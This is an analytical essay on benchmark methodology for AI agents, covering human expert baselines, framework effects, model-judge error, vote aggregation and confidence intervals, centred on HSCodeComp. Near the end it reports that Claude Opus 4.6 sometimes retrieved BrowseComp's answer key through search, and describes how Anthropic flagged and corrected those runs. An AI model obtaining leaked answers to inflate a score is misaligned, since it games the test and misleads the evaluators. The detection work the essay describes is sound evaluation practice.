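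55 + 27/2 = 68.5%

of the time. The difference between 68.5% and 92% comes from deciding which disagreements were the fault of the question. Many of these decisions were surely right, since nobody should lose a point for failing to guess what an ambiguous question meant. But a question that both annotators honestly got wrong could not count as valid, so some of the questions that were hardest for people may have dropped out.

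Question selection raised the human score on GAIA and lowered it on BrowseComp. Mialon and colleagues removed GAIA questions when people couldn't reproduce the answer, while BrowseComp's writers aimed for questions that people couldn't answer quickly. These choices explain part of the gap between the human scores of 92% on GAIA and 25.3% on BrowseComp.

A reused human baseline may also cover a different set of questions from the one the agents answered. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across many benchmarks, tests them on GAIA's 165 public questions, where the best agent listed scored 64.8%. GAIA's human score comes from the whole set of valid questions. The two scores differ by 27 points, but some of that gap could reflect a different mix of easy and hard questions.

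### A baseline of 10%

*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lowest human scores for any agent benchmark. Its tasks span several websites. In one, the user wants five science-fiction films from IMDb, narrative techniques from Letterboxd reviews, related books from Goodreads, research papers on AI ethics and two long YouTube videos, each with its own conditions on ratings, dates or length.

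The participants were twelve graduate students in computer science. They had up to an hour per task and took 16.3 minutes on average. The model judge that scored the agents also scored the students, using the same criteria. The students completed 10.0% of the tasks perfectly and earned 35.0% on a scale that gives partial credit. The best agent on perfect completion, Manus, scored 8.0%. Comet, another commercial agent, outscored the students on partial credit with 48.0%.

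These students had also checked the benchmark's tasks by carrying out each one on the live websites to confirm that it was possible, so their 10% rate of perfect scores can't mean that they were unable to do the other 90%. Xu and colleagues looked through the failed attempts and found that people typically missed a single condition in a long task. The strict measure gives no credit for such an attempt, even if everything else is right.

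Low pay may have contributed. The students earned one dollar per task for annotation. They spent an average of 16.3 minutes on each baseline task, barely a quarter of the time allowed, so the same rate would come to about $3.70 an hour. With higher pay, they might have spent another ten minutes checking each answer against the instructions.

The students' partial score also depends on which language model grades the answers. It fell to between 25.9% and 32.2% when Xu and colleagues had four other models score the same answers. Comet still scored higher than the students, who still scored higher than an agent running on a DeepSeek model.

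Xu and colleagues report that the students' output averaged about 71,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is more than 50,000 words, too many for anyone to write in 16 minutes. The count may include copied web pages or a recording of the session, but without an explanation it can't be compared with the length of an agent's answer.

Xu and colleagues rightly use the human score to gauge how hard the tasks are under their strict measure, not as a target for agents. An agent that reached 11% would have beaten twelve hurried students on a demanding checklist, but that would be little evidence that it could replace a careful assistant. Their claim that "no agent matches human deliberation" is less careful, since two of the agents spent longer on each task than the students did.

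### When the expert and the gold label disagree

When a participant's answer differs from the gold label, either one may be wrong. The history of GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how hard it can be to tell which. GPQA tests knowledge and reasoning more than search, but Rein, Hou and colleagues, who published it in 2023, took unusual care in measuring the human scores.

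Rein and colleagues had a specialist write each question, then asked two other specialists in the same field, who had or were studying for a doctorate, to answer it. They paid these experts bonuses for correct answers. The experts chose the answer labeled correct 65% of the time. After answering, they saw the writer's answer and explanation and gave their opinion of both.

Experts found the correct answer themselves on 65% of the questions. In some of the remaining 35%, the expert read the explanation and admitted to a clear mistake. Rein and colleagues get a figure of 74% when they leave these mistakes out, and some later comparisons use it as the human score. But those experts still answered incorrectly, and an agent gets no second chance after reading the explanation. The 74% is better read as an estimate of how often experts accept the labeled answer than of how often they find it.

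The other 26% could be wrong labels, ambiguous questions or mistakes that the expert didn't recognize. Expert accuracy would be 65% if every label were right, but 88% (65 of every 74 sound questions) if all the labels in this 26% were wrong. The experts' later opinions narrow this range only a little, because a confident written explanation can persuade an expert to accept a wrong answer.

Selecting questions by whether experts answered them correctly can inflate the expert score. Rein and colleagues made a smaller set, GPQA Diamond, from questions that both experts had answered correctly, with an allowance for experts who had clearly recognized their own mistake. The experts scored 81.3% on this set, but Rein and colleagues had used those same answers to choose the questions. When OpenAI later recruited its own experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, they scored 69.7%. The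 drop of almost 12 points is consistent with losing the benefit of selection, though the two groups may also have differed in ability or effort.

The 95.0% expert score on HSCodeComp could have the same weakness, because the benchmark excludes products whose classification its own experts couldn't settle. Equally skilled new experts might score lower.

### Experts in different markets

Hu and colleagues' FinSearchComp has 635 questions that ask for financial information such as recent prices and historical company data. The questions are divided into two sets, one for global markets and one for Greater China, with separate expert scores for each. Finance experts scored about 75% on the global set, roughly 6 points ahead of the best agent, and about 88% on the Greater China set, roughly 34 points ahead.

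A single average would have hidden this difference. Its cause is unclear because the two sets contain different questions. The Chinese set may have been easier for people, or the experts may have been more familiar with the Chinese market and where to find its data.

Distinguishing the two causes would require both kinds of expert to answer both sets of questions. Specialization could matter in customs too, since a classifier who specializes in clothing could do very well on HSCodeComp's T-shirts and badly on its electronics. Lan and colleagues describe their annotators as able to classify goods across the whole tariff, but a breakdown of their 95.0% score by chapter would show whether they scored well in all of it.

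### Physicians with and without reference materials

Two stages of a Microsoft project on medical diagnosis show how much testing conditions can matter. In the 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive tests. The participant starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders medical tests and commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, got about 80% of the cases right in its standard form.

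The human participants were 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years in practice. On average, they got 20% right on a sample of the cases. They were generalists, however, and the journal chooses these cases because they are difficult even for specialists. They also could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source of medical information.

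That last rule exists because the cases and their answers have been published, so a physician with a search engine might have found the article. But in practice, doctors look things up and refer unusual patients to colleagues. A language model has also learned from a great deal of medical writing during training, and testers can't remove that knowledge for the test.

Microsoft later published a version of the study in *Science*, and *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the results. This time the physicians had reference materials. They got 36% of the very hard journal cases right, and the AI system got 83%. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians scored 47% and the system scored 80%.

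The gap was therefore about 60 points on the journal cases in the preprint, 47 on those in *Science*, and 33 on the emergency cases. The whole rise from 20% to 36% can't be attributed to the reference materials, because the two tests may have differed in other ways. To measure the effect of the materials alone, researchers would have to randomly assign similar physicians to work on the same cases with or without them.

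The system was well ahead in every version, so the rule about references affects the size of its lead but not the conclusion that it beat these physicians. The 60-point gap compares the system with generalists working alone, from memory, on some of the hardest cases in medicine, so it doesn't measure the difference between AI and doctors in general.

The table sets these baselines side by side.

| Test | People | Connection with the gold labels | Human score |
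|---|---|---|---|
| HSCodeComp | "Experienced human experts" | Not stated | 95.0% |
| BrowseComp | Question writers | Wrote other questions in the set | 25.3% |
| GAIA | New annotators | Their answers helped to decide which questions were valid | 92% |
| CAP | Twelve graduate students | Had checked the tasks | 10.0% fully correct |
| GPQA | Specialists with or studying for doctorates | Had reviewed the questions | 65% |
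| GPQA Diamond | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Took no part in building the set | 69.7% |
| Medical diagnosis, 2025 | Generalist physicians without references | Took no part in writing the cases | 20% |
| Medical diagnosis, 2026 | Generalist physicians with references | Took no part in writing the cases | 36% on journal cases |

### Recommendations and the question of cost

Kevin Wei, Paskov and colleagues explained how to improve human baselines in a 2025 paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. (BrowseComp's Wei is a different person.) They drew on measurement theory, the study of how to turn abilities into meaningful numbers, to write a checklist that covers a baseline from design to publication.

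Researchers measuring an expert baseline should first name the population it represents, such as licensed customs brokers, and then recruit people who resemble that population. They should test enough people to support the comparison they want to make. People and models should answer the same items, with instructions and scoring that are as similar as possible. Researchers should publish a description of the participants, their training and pay, the time and tools they had, and the uncertainty in their score, along with the individual answers where privacy allows.

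Kevin Wei and colleagues then applied the checklist to 115 published human baselines. They found shortcomings in methods and reporting, and concluded that existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable claims that a model is better than people. HSCodeComp's experts outscored the AI systems, but the same objection applies, because an undocumented baseline can exaggerate a human lead as easily as an AI lead.

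Experts are expensive, so a small research group may have to choose between a better baseline and a larger benchmark. Kevin Wei and colleagues accept that not every project can afford the ideal design, but they say researchers with fewer resources can still report what they did and limit their claims to match. Stating that three colleagues answered 40 questions in an afternoon, for example, takes very little effort and keeps readers from assuming the baseline was more rigorous than it was.

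For HSCodeComp, even a fairly good expert baseline would have been affordable. Having five licensed brokers from outside the panel each classify the same 100 products would cost $690 at the published $1.38 per product, or about $2,900 if they took ten minutes per product at $34.60 an hour. For comparison, Lan and colleagues ran an agent up to 16 times per product to test whether majority voting improved its answers. At their figure of 11 cents per run, 16 runs on all 632 products cost about $1,100.

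The brokers could classify each product in two stages. They would first choose a code based only on the record that the agents receive, and could then change it after opening the product's web page. The first answers would give a score directly comparable with an agent's. Comparing them with the second answers would show how many errors come from missing information, such as the material of a knife handle or whether the stickers come in a roll.

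Having five brokers classify the same product would also help check the gold labels. If four of the five independently chose imitation jewelry for the bracelet, the makers would have good reason to recheck their label before counting those answers as mistakes. Another expert could then choose between the two codes without knowing which was the gold label. The makers should publish the brokers' score against both the original and corrected labels, because the agents had to match the original ones.

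## How an agent's score is produced

Lan and colleagues explain how they obtained the agents' 46.8% in far more detail than the experts' 95.0%. They ran GPT-5 in six agent frameworks, and its score ranged from 26.4% to 46.8%. The top score depends on the framework, the tools, the product information and the scoring rule as well as the model.

### One model, six frameworks

GPT-5 got 28.96% of the ten-digit codes right without tools, using only the text of each product record. It was then given the same text in six open-source frameworks with the same standard search tools. It scored 42.72% in SmolAgents, 41.30% in both AWorld and AgentOrchestra, 37.34% in OWL, 35.44% in WebSailor and 26.42% in Cognitive Kernel. The headline score of 46.83% comes from SmolAgents with product images added, which the other five frameworks couldn't accept. The paper's opening chart shows that score next to AgentOrchestra's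 41.3%, but about four of the 5.5 points between them come from the images.

Lan and colleagues write that agent frameworks consistently outperform models on their own, but GPT-5 got 16 more products right without the Cognitive Kernel framework than with it. They don't explain why. A framework can hurt performance by, for example, ending a search too early or filling the model's context with irrelevant results.

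The tools were most effective against codes that aren't in the current tariff. On its own, GPT-5 gave 104 outdated codes and 93 invented ones, compared with 34 and 10 in SmolAgents. But with the tools, it gave the correct code in only 58 of those 197 cases. In many of the others, it presumably gave a real code for the wrong product, an error an agent can't detect by checking that a code exists.

The choice of model matters as much as the framework. The table compares five models with and without SmolAgents, using text only.

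| Model | Without tools | In SmolAgents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.96% | 42.72% | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.42% | 34.49% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 18.35% | 22.03% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.87% | 33.70% | 21.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 3.80% | 17.43% | 13.6 |

GPT-4o scored more than six points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 without tools but almost twelve points lower with them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have memorized few tariff codes but used the searches well. A test without tools would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing between the two models for an agent.

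The best framework may also depend on the model. With GPT-5, WebSailor scored about six points below AWorld and AgentOrchestra. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 31.21%, slightly above AgentOrchestra's 30.61% and AWorld's 29.24%. The differences with Gemini are too small to rank the three frameworks, but WebSailor no longer trailed the other two.

The Gemini runs in these three frameworks probably used a different set of products. Lan and colleagues report five accuracies for each framework, one per level of the code. All fifteen correspond to a whole number of products out of 660, but none to a whole number out of 632. The most likely explanation is that the runs used an earlier version of the benchmark with 28 more products. This can't account for Gemini's 12-point deficit in AWorld, but it means the comparison with GPT-5 isn't accurate to the two decimal places reported.

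### Changing one part at a time

Lan and colleagues also changed single parts of the set-up while keeping GPT-5 as the model. One product is worth about 0.16 points.

| Change | Framework | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add product images | SmolAgents | 42.72% | 46.83% |
| Remove the tariff text | SmolAgents | 46.83% | 36.73% |
| Remove past rulings | SmolAgents | 46.83% | 46.53% |
| Add the experts' six rules | SmolAgents | 46.83% | 43.83% |
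| Add the experts' six rules | AWorld | 41.30% | 42.95% |
| Add the experts' six rules | WebSailor | 35.44% | 35.34% |
| Reason less before using tools | WebSailor | 35.44% | 40.82% |
| Have the agent review its own work | SmolAgents | 42.72% | 42.57% |

Images helped GPT-5 much more than the other models. In SmolAgents, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.95 points from them and GPT-4o gained 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.10, a result that Lan and colleagues include in the 2025 version of their paper but not in the final one.

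Removing the tariff text had the largest effect, but the resulting score of 36.73% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of products out of 632. It equals 18 out of 49, and the subset used for commercial agents has 49 products. It also equals 227 out of 618, which would make sense if a few runs had failed. The raw count would show which explanation is right. If the test covered only the 49 products, the score should be compared with SmolAgents' 42.86% on that subset, and the drop is three products.

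The paper gives inconsistent figures for the effect of removing past rulings. The table and the main text report a loss of 0.3 points, or two products, but an appendix discussing the same table reports a loss of 4.61 points, or 29 products. The table also lists a score of 43.83% with all the resources in place, and compared with that score, removing the rulings would have raised the result by 2.7 points. The 0.3-point loss best fits the annotators' experience that related rulings were very rare, but the published figures can't establish that it is correct.

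The experts' six rules should have brought agents' answers closer to the gold labels, because the annotators used the same rules to choose those labels. The final paper instead concludes that the rules make agents worse, but it leaves out AWorld, which improved with them in the 2025 version. With the rules, SmolAgents got 19 fewer products right and AWorld got about ten more. WebSailor's score changed by 0.10 points, which is less than one product, so one of its two scores must contain a small error.

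WebSailor normally has the model reason at length. When Lan and colleagues reduced this to a moderate amount, it scored 37.34%, and when they had it call tools directly, it scored 40.82%. Calling tools directly closed 5.4 of the 7.3 points between WebSailor and SmolAgents, so most of the gap came from how much each framework told the model to think first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar effect on BrowseComp, where the model did better with its separate reasoning step switched off. Anthropic left reasoning on for two other tests with search tools, so less reasoning isn't always better. Developers who choose the best setting for each benchmark also gain a small advantage from the choice itself, unless they make that choice using separate questions.

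An agent's score also depends on how much searching its developers allow. When its context fills up, Opus 4.6 can summarize its earlier work and continue. Its accuracy on BrowseComp rose meaningfully as Anthropic raised the limit from one million tokens to ten million. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't benefit from a higher limit.

### What the agents could see

The annotators and the agents could both consult the tariff and past rulings. The annotators also had each product's web page and the six rules. The open-source agents in the main results had neither, and only SmolAgents received an image. The commercial agents could open web pages because Lan and colleagues could not stop them.

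It is unclear how much of a past ruling the agents could read. Lan and colleagues write that agents reached the rulings database through a web-browsing tool, but also that the evaluation excluded the tool for visiting web pages. If the agents saw only the short extracts search returns, they may have seen a ruling's title and code without the officials' reasons. That would help explain why the rulings added so little.

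When an agent fails because it lacks a tool, the failure can look like poor reasoning. One of the 900 search questions in *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) was which major US airports had risen in the official punctuality rankings. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that supposedly held all the data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files and stopped. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent also came across the data, but kept looking elsewhere and got part of the answer.

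Comparisons between companies also often mix set-ups. Kaggle, the Google-owned platform that runs DeepSearchQA's public ranking, scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 40.2%. Anthropic tested its successor, Opus 4.6, with its own search tools, maximum effort and up to ten million tokens per question, and reported 91.3%. It charted that result beside Kaggle's scores for Google and OpenAI models. Part of the 51-point gap between the two Claude models is surely due to a better model, but the published figures don't separate that improvement from the effect of the tools and the larger token limit.

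### Exact match and partial credit

HSCodeComp scores answers by exact match. The agent puts a single code in a marked box at the end of its answer, and a program removes formatting differences and compares the code with the gold label. This method takes little compute, gives the same result every time and requires no judgment. However, an agent that finds the right code scores zero if it returns the code in the wrong format or reaches its length limit before answering.

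Exact match gives no credit for partly correct codes, so WebSailor's code for a women's T-shirt scored the same as an invented code. A benchmark could instead award 0.2 points for each correct level (two, four, six, eight and ten digits). WebSailor's T-shirt code would then score 0.8 points, and GPT-5's code for the kitchen knife would score 0.6. With the same answers, the best agent's score would rise from 46.8% to 63.1%.

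Those weights are arbitrary, however, and shared digits are a crude measure of answer quality. The agent's jewelry code for the diabetic bracelet would still score zero, although customs rulings support it. Lan and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting accuracy at each level separately, so readers can choose the level that matters to them.

### Scoring a list

Many DeepSearchQA questions require a complete list as the answer. For example, one requires listing every country with a population of one to two million, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An agent can miss some countries, add wrong ones, or do both.

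Gupta and colleagues measure precision (P), the share of the agent's items that are correct, and recall (R), the share of the correct items that the agent found. They combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose four countries are correct, and the agent lists five, of which three are right. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is 0.9 / 1.35 = 0.67. On a second measure, "fully correct", this answer scores zero. So does an answer with all four correct countries and one wrong one, although its F1 is 0.89.

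Which model ranks first can depend on the measure. GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, got 59.4% of the answers fully correct, against 56.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, a difference within the margin of error. On F1, Gemini 3 Pro led by 76.9% to 73.2%.

F1 also gives extra items and missing items equal weight, which may not suit the user. Recall matters more to someone who plans to check every country on the list, because they can easily delete a wrong one but may never notice a missing one.

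### When a model marks the answers

Gupta and colleagues use a model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, because a program can compare two customs codes but can't easily determine whether a sentence names the same country as the gold label. The judge receives the question, the gold answers and the agent's response, marks each gold answer as present or absent, and lists anything extra. They don't report checking its decisions against human judgments.

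A judge's mistakes affect strong and weak agents differently. Let a be an agent's true accuracy, r the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is then

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

If the judge rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, an agent with a true accuracy of 25% scores 27.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two agents from 65 percentage points to 58.5. Long lists are more vulnerable to these errors under a strict measure, because the judge has to mark every item correctly. With ten items and an independent 5% chance of error on each, the judge marks the whole list correctly only about 60% of the time.

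Researchers validate a judge by having people independently make a sample of the same decisions. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) report a small check of this kind in *Chaining the Evidence*. They train search agents by rewarding them for documenting each step as well as for the final answer. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks whether the agent has named each person, place or thing hidden in the question, and whether the pages it cites support each required fact.

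In a manual review of ten runs, the judge was right about 97.7% of the hidden names (125 of 128) and 95.1% of the facts (156 of 164). Even if all 164 decisions about facts were independent, the judge's true accuracy on facts could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 98%. They weren't fully independent, since they came from only ten runs of one agent, and a single confusing run could have caused several of the errors.

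The check also covers only the judge that gave rewards during training. A different model, GPT-5-Chat, graded the final answers on the benchmarks, so the 97.7% and 95.1% are not evidence that the published benchmark scores are accurate.

*LUDIUS* (2026) offers a more informative comparison, although it tests everyday interactions between people and robots, not search. Its judge agreed with the majority view of three annotators about 90% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.8, and the annotators agreed with each other about as often. The annotators' own agreement matters because a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time may be as good as another person on a subjective question, but poor on a question that people always answer alike. The judge also reproduced all its original outcomes when it marked 273 episodes again, which shows that it is consistent, though it could still be repeating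 the same mistakes.

Researchers can also test a judge by replacing it with another and comparing the scores. In CAP, the benchmark of tasks across several websites, changing the judge lowered the students' partial score by up to nine points. A gap of a few points between two agents would be hard to trust if it depended on the choice of judge.

Even error-free grading of final answers doesn't show how an agent reached them. Zhang, Lv and colleagues looked at BrowseComp questions that three versions of their agent had all answered correctly. The questions contained 10.1 required facts on average, but the agents supported only 4.0 to 5.2 of them with cited evidence that led to the answer. They had either left the other facts unchecked or failed to cite the evidence, but they still got full marks.

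### Answers that leak through search

An agent that can search the web may find pages that discuss the benchmark and give its answers. For its tests on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. It then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the records of all runs and flag any in which the agent seemed to have found an answer on such a page. Staff reviewed the flagged runs and counted the confirmed cases as wrong.

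In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after improving its method for detecting cases where the model had obtained the answer key instead of working out the answer. For the best single-agent set-up, the new method flagged three cases that the earlier method had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

In the other set-up, one agent divides the work among several others. The method flagged eleven cases, and Anthropic blocked the sources and ran those questions again. The agents got eight of them right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, as it did for the single agent, the score would have been about 85.9%. A rerun is fairer to an agent that could have found the answer without those sources, but using different rules for the two set-ups makes their scores slightly harder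 to compare.

These corrections are tiny compared with most human-AI gaps. But they cover only the cases found with the improved method, and Anthropic rechecked only the best of its single-agent set-ups, so the scores for the others may still include a few leaked answers.

HSCodeComp will need similar precautions because its products and gold labels have been public since 2025 and its standard tools include Google search. The first agents were probably tested before the release, but a newer agent could find the dataset online. Lan and colleagues don't describe any measure to prevent this.

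A fixed document collection like the one in BrowseComp-Plus removes most of the problem of leaked answers, because agents can't reach web pages that give them away. All agents also search the same material, and changes in Google's results can't affect their scores. But the search is less like real work, because the benchmark's makers have already made sure that the collection contains the evidence. A fixed collection also doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training.

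This approach would work well for customs classification. If every agent used a saved copy of the tariff and rulings from a single date, they would all apply the same law, and it would be clear which year's codes count as correct.

### Running the same test again

An agent can give different answers to the same question, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck. Lan and colleagues took the most common code from up to 16 SmolAgents runs, but this hardly improved accuracy.

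Voting helps when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. If an agent finds the right code in 40% of runs and its wrong answers are spread over many codes, a vote will usually pick the right one. But if the right code is for men's T-shirts, and the agent chooses it in 40% of runs and the women's code in the other 60%, a vote over three runs lowers its chance of being right from 40% to about 35%, and adding more runs lowers it further. The flat result on HSCodeComp suggests that the agent often repeats the same wrong code.

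Repeated attempts look much more useful in DeepSearchQA, where the share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 85.7% with eight. But Gupta and colleagues don't explain how they chose among the attempts. If they counted a question as solved when any of the eight answers was right, a user couldn't get the same benefit without knowing which answer was right.

Variation between runs also makes small experimental effects hard to interpret. Suppose that for a third of the products, SmolAgents has a 50% chance of getting each one right, and that its answers for the rest never change. Two runs with the same setup would then often differ by a point or two, and about one pair in twenty would differ by more than three points. The three-point drop after the experts' rules were added could be partly due to this variation.

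When Lan and colleagues added images to the input of GPT-5 without tools, 6.42% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 6.17% from right to wrong. They blame the way the model processes images. To support that explanation, they would also need to know how many answers change when GPT-5 reads the same text twice. Zhang, Lv and colleagues reduce the effect of variation between runs by averaging three runs on each of their three smaller benchmarks.

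An agent with a high average score may still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that are closely related. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Given four attempts within a family, they always got at least one right, but got all four right only 85.8% of the time on average.

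Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 0.97⁴, or about 89%, chance of being right four times in a row. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide this weakness because they reward a model's best performance.

A single-run score on HSCodeComp doesn't show how many products an agent would get right four times in a row. The best agent scored 46.8%. If it had that chance on every product, it would get about 5% of them right all four times, but the share would be 46.8% if it got the same products right on every run. The true share is somewhere between the two, and Lan and colleagues could narrow the range by publishing the individual answers from their 16 runs.

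## The size of the gap: steps, sampling error and label error

The experts scored 95.0% and the best agent scored 46.8%, a gap of 48.2 percentage points. Other ways of comparing the two scores are just as legitimate, and some make the experts' lead look much larger.

### Points, errors and odds

Let E be the experts' score and A the agent's score. The difference, E − A, is how many more products per 100 the experts classify correctly. The gap can also be measured as a ratio of error rates. The agent misclassifies 53.2% of the products and the experts 5.0%, so the agent makes 10.6 times as many mistakes. An importer who pays for each wrong code may care more about this ratio.

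Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The experts' odds are 19 and the agent's are 0.88, so the odds ratio is 21.6. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use both the difference and the odds ratio to compare models. The odds ratio has the advantage of showing the same gap whether one counts right or wrong answers. A simple ratio of counts depends on that choice, since the experts have only twice as many right answers as the agent, but the agent has over ten times as many wrong ones.

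The table also includes the newer agent from the same company, which scored 65.0%.

| Measure | Formula | Agent at 46.8% | Agent at 65.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | E − A | 48.2 points | 30.0 points |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − A) / (1 − E) | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Ratio of odds | [E / (1 − E)] / [A / (1 − A)] | 21.6 | 10.2 |

The newer agent closed 38% of the gap in points, and it halved the odds ratio.

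Both ratios depend heavily on the expert score because they divide by the experts' small error rate. If the experts' true score were 97%, the difference would rise only from 48.2 to 50.2 points, but the ratio of error rates would rise from 10.6 to 17.7 and the odds ratio from 21.6 to 36.8. Since nobody outside the project knows how Lan and colleagues obtained the 95.0%, the difference in points is the safest of the three measures to quote.

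### Where the agent loses its points

A ten-digit code is right only if every level of it is right, so the agent's score is a product of the accuracies at each step. Lan and colleagues calculate these conditional accuracies, meaning the share of products the agent gets right at one level among those it got right at the level before. For the best agent they are 82.06% for the chapter, 87.81% for the heading, 86.57% for the subheading and 75.07% for the last four digits:

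0.8206 × 0.8781 × 0.8657 × 0.7507 = 0.4683.

They conclude that the decline is steepest in the last four digits, where the rules are specific to the United States. But the 75.07% covers two steps, the duty line and the statistical number. The paper's main results include an eight-digit score of 52.38%, so the two steps can be separated. The published percentages fit 630 products rather than 632, so the counts below are out of 630. The average number of options comes from the tariff's totals at each level.

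| Step | Average number of options | Right so far | Lost at this step | Accuracy at this step | GPT-5 with images but no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 96 | 517 | 113 | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Heading | 13 | 454 | 63 | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Subheading | 4.6 | 393 | 61 | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| US rate line | 2.0 | 330 | 63 | 84.0% | 69.1% |
| Statistical number | 1.7 | 295 | 35 | 89.4% | 70.6% |

When the steps are measured separately, the agent does worst on the first, choosing the chapter. A third of its 335 failures had the wrong chapter, and only 35 were wrong in just the last two digits. The paper's conclusion fits GPT-5 without tools much better, because that model's accuracy falls sharply at the two American levels.

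The last two columns also show that the tools raised accuracy over the last four digits from 49% to 75% but did not improve the choice of chapter. Looking up a code helps once the agent is in the right part of the tariff. The choice of chapter depends more on the section and chapter notes and on knowing what the product is, though some of the 113 products may have had records too poor for anyone to classify them.

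Lan and colleagues don't give expert scores for the shorter codes, but a person who gets all ten digits right also gets the first two right, so the experts' score at every level must be between 95% and 100%. The gap is therefore 13 to 18 points for the chapter and 43 to 48 points for the eight digits that determine the duty.

### How a small difference grows along a chain

The agent's average accuracy per step is 82.7%, the fourth root of 46.83%. The same calculation for a 95% expert gives 98.7%. A difference of 16 points per step is enough to produce a gap of 48 points after four steps.

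If both kept up these rates on chains of other lengths, the gap would change a great deal:

| Steps | Expert | Agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 83% | 16 |
| 2 | 97% | 68% | 29 |
| 4 | 95% | 47% | 48 |
| 10 | 88% | 15% | 73 |
| 20 | 77% | 2% | 75 |
| 40 | 60% | 0% | 60 |

As chains get longer, the gap widens at first and then narrows, because the agent's score can't fall below zero while the expert's continues to drop. A benchmark's makers can therefore produce a gap of almost any size between the same agent and expert by changing the length of the chains. Comparing HSCodeComp's gap in points with that of a benchmark whose questions take two steps, or twenty, is weak evidence of which skill agents lack more.

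Some steps are harder than others, but the calculation treats them all as equally hard. An agent choosing a chapter has 96 options, but many rate lines have just one statistical number under them, so an agent that reaches such a line has no choice to make at the last step. The number of steps also depends partly on how they are defined. With five levels instead of four, the averages are 85.9% for the agent and 99.0% for the expert.

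The other assumption, that success at one step is independent of success at the next, is harder to defend, because some products are more confusing than others at every step. Suppose the agent gets every step right on 40% of products and has a 58% chance at each step on the remaining 60%. Its score after four steps is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.58⁴ = 46.8%, the same as before. But after eight steps it would still score 40.8%, compared with 21.9% if the steps were independent. Its measured accuracy at each step would also rise, from 75% at the first to 90% at the fourth, without any improvement in the agent, because many of the confusing products would already have dropped out.

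The 98.7% for experts is even more speculative. It was calculated by taking a root of a single published number, without observing experts at work. The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that a person who finds no suitable subheading can go back and change the heading. The per-step figures are useful for showing how errors build up, but they shouldn't be used to predict scores on a different task.

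### The margin of error around 46.8%

The 632 products are a sample of the products the benchmark's makers could have picked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating benchmark questions in this way, as draws from a much larger unseen set, and reporting a standard error with every score. For a share p of n questions, the standard error is

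√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error for the best agent is √(0.4683 × 0.5317 / 632) = 0.0198, or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval is the agent's score of 46.8% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (3.9 points), or 42.9% to 50.7%.

Model developers still often omit such intervals, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating them. Lan and colleagues include them, and their interval for the best agent is the same as the one above. But they write it as "±7.78%", which is its full width, and compare it with margins of ±8.2% and ±8.7% on GAIA. The correct margin is ±3.89%, so their benchmark is about twice as precise as they report.

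They also argue that more products would hardly help, since the interval narrowed by only 0.21 points when the sample grew from 600 to 632. That is what the formula predicts when a sample grows by 5%. The interval would keep narrowing as the sample grew, although each further reduction takes more products than the last. Twice as many products would reduce the margin to about 2.8 points, and four times as many would reduce it to about 1.9.

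The formula can't produce an interval for the experts' 95.0% because n, the number of products they answered, is missing. With 200 products, a reasonable interval would run from 91% to 97%, and with 100 products from 89% to 98%. This uncertainty barely affects the gap in percentage points but matters much more for the ratio of error rates. If the experts answered 200 products, that ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to about 19, even with the agent's score held fixed.

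The simple formula is unreliable for high scores on small samples. With 19 right answers out of 20, it gives an interval that ends at 105%. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated benchmarks and found that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. The intervals for 100 and 200 products in the paragraph above use the Wilson formula. At 632 products and a score near 50%, the choice of formula makes almost no difference.

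### Products that share a code

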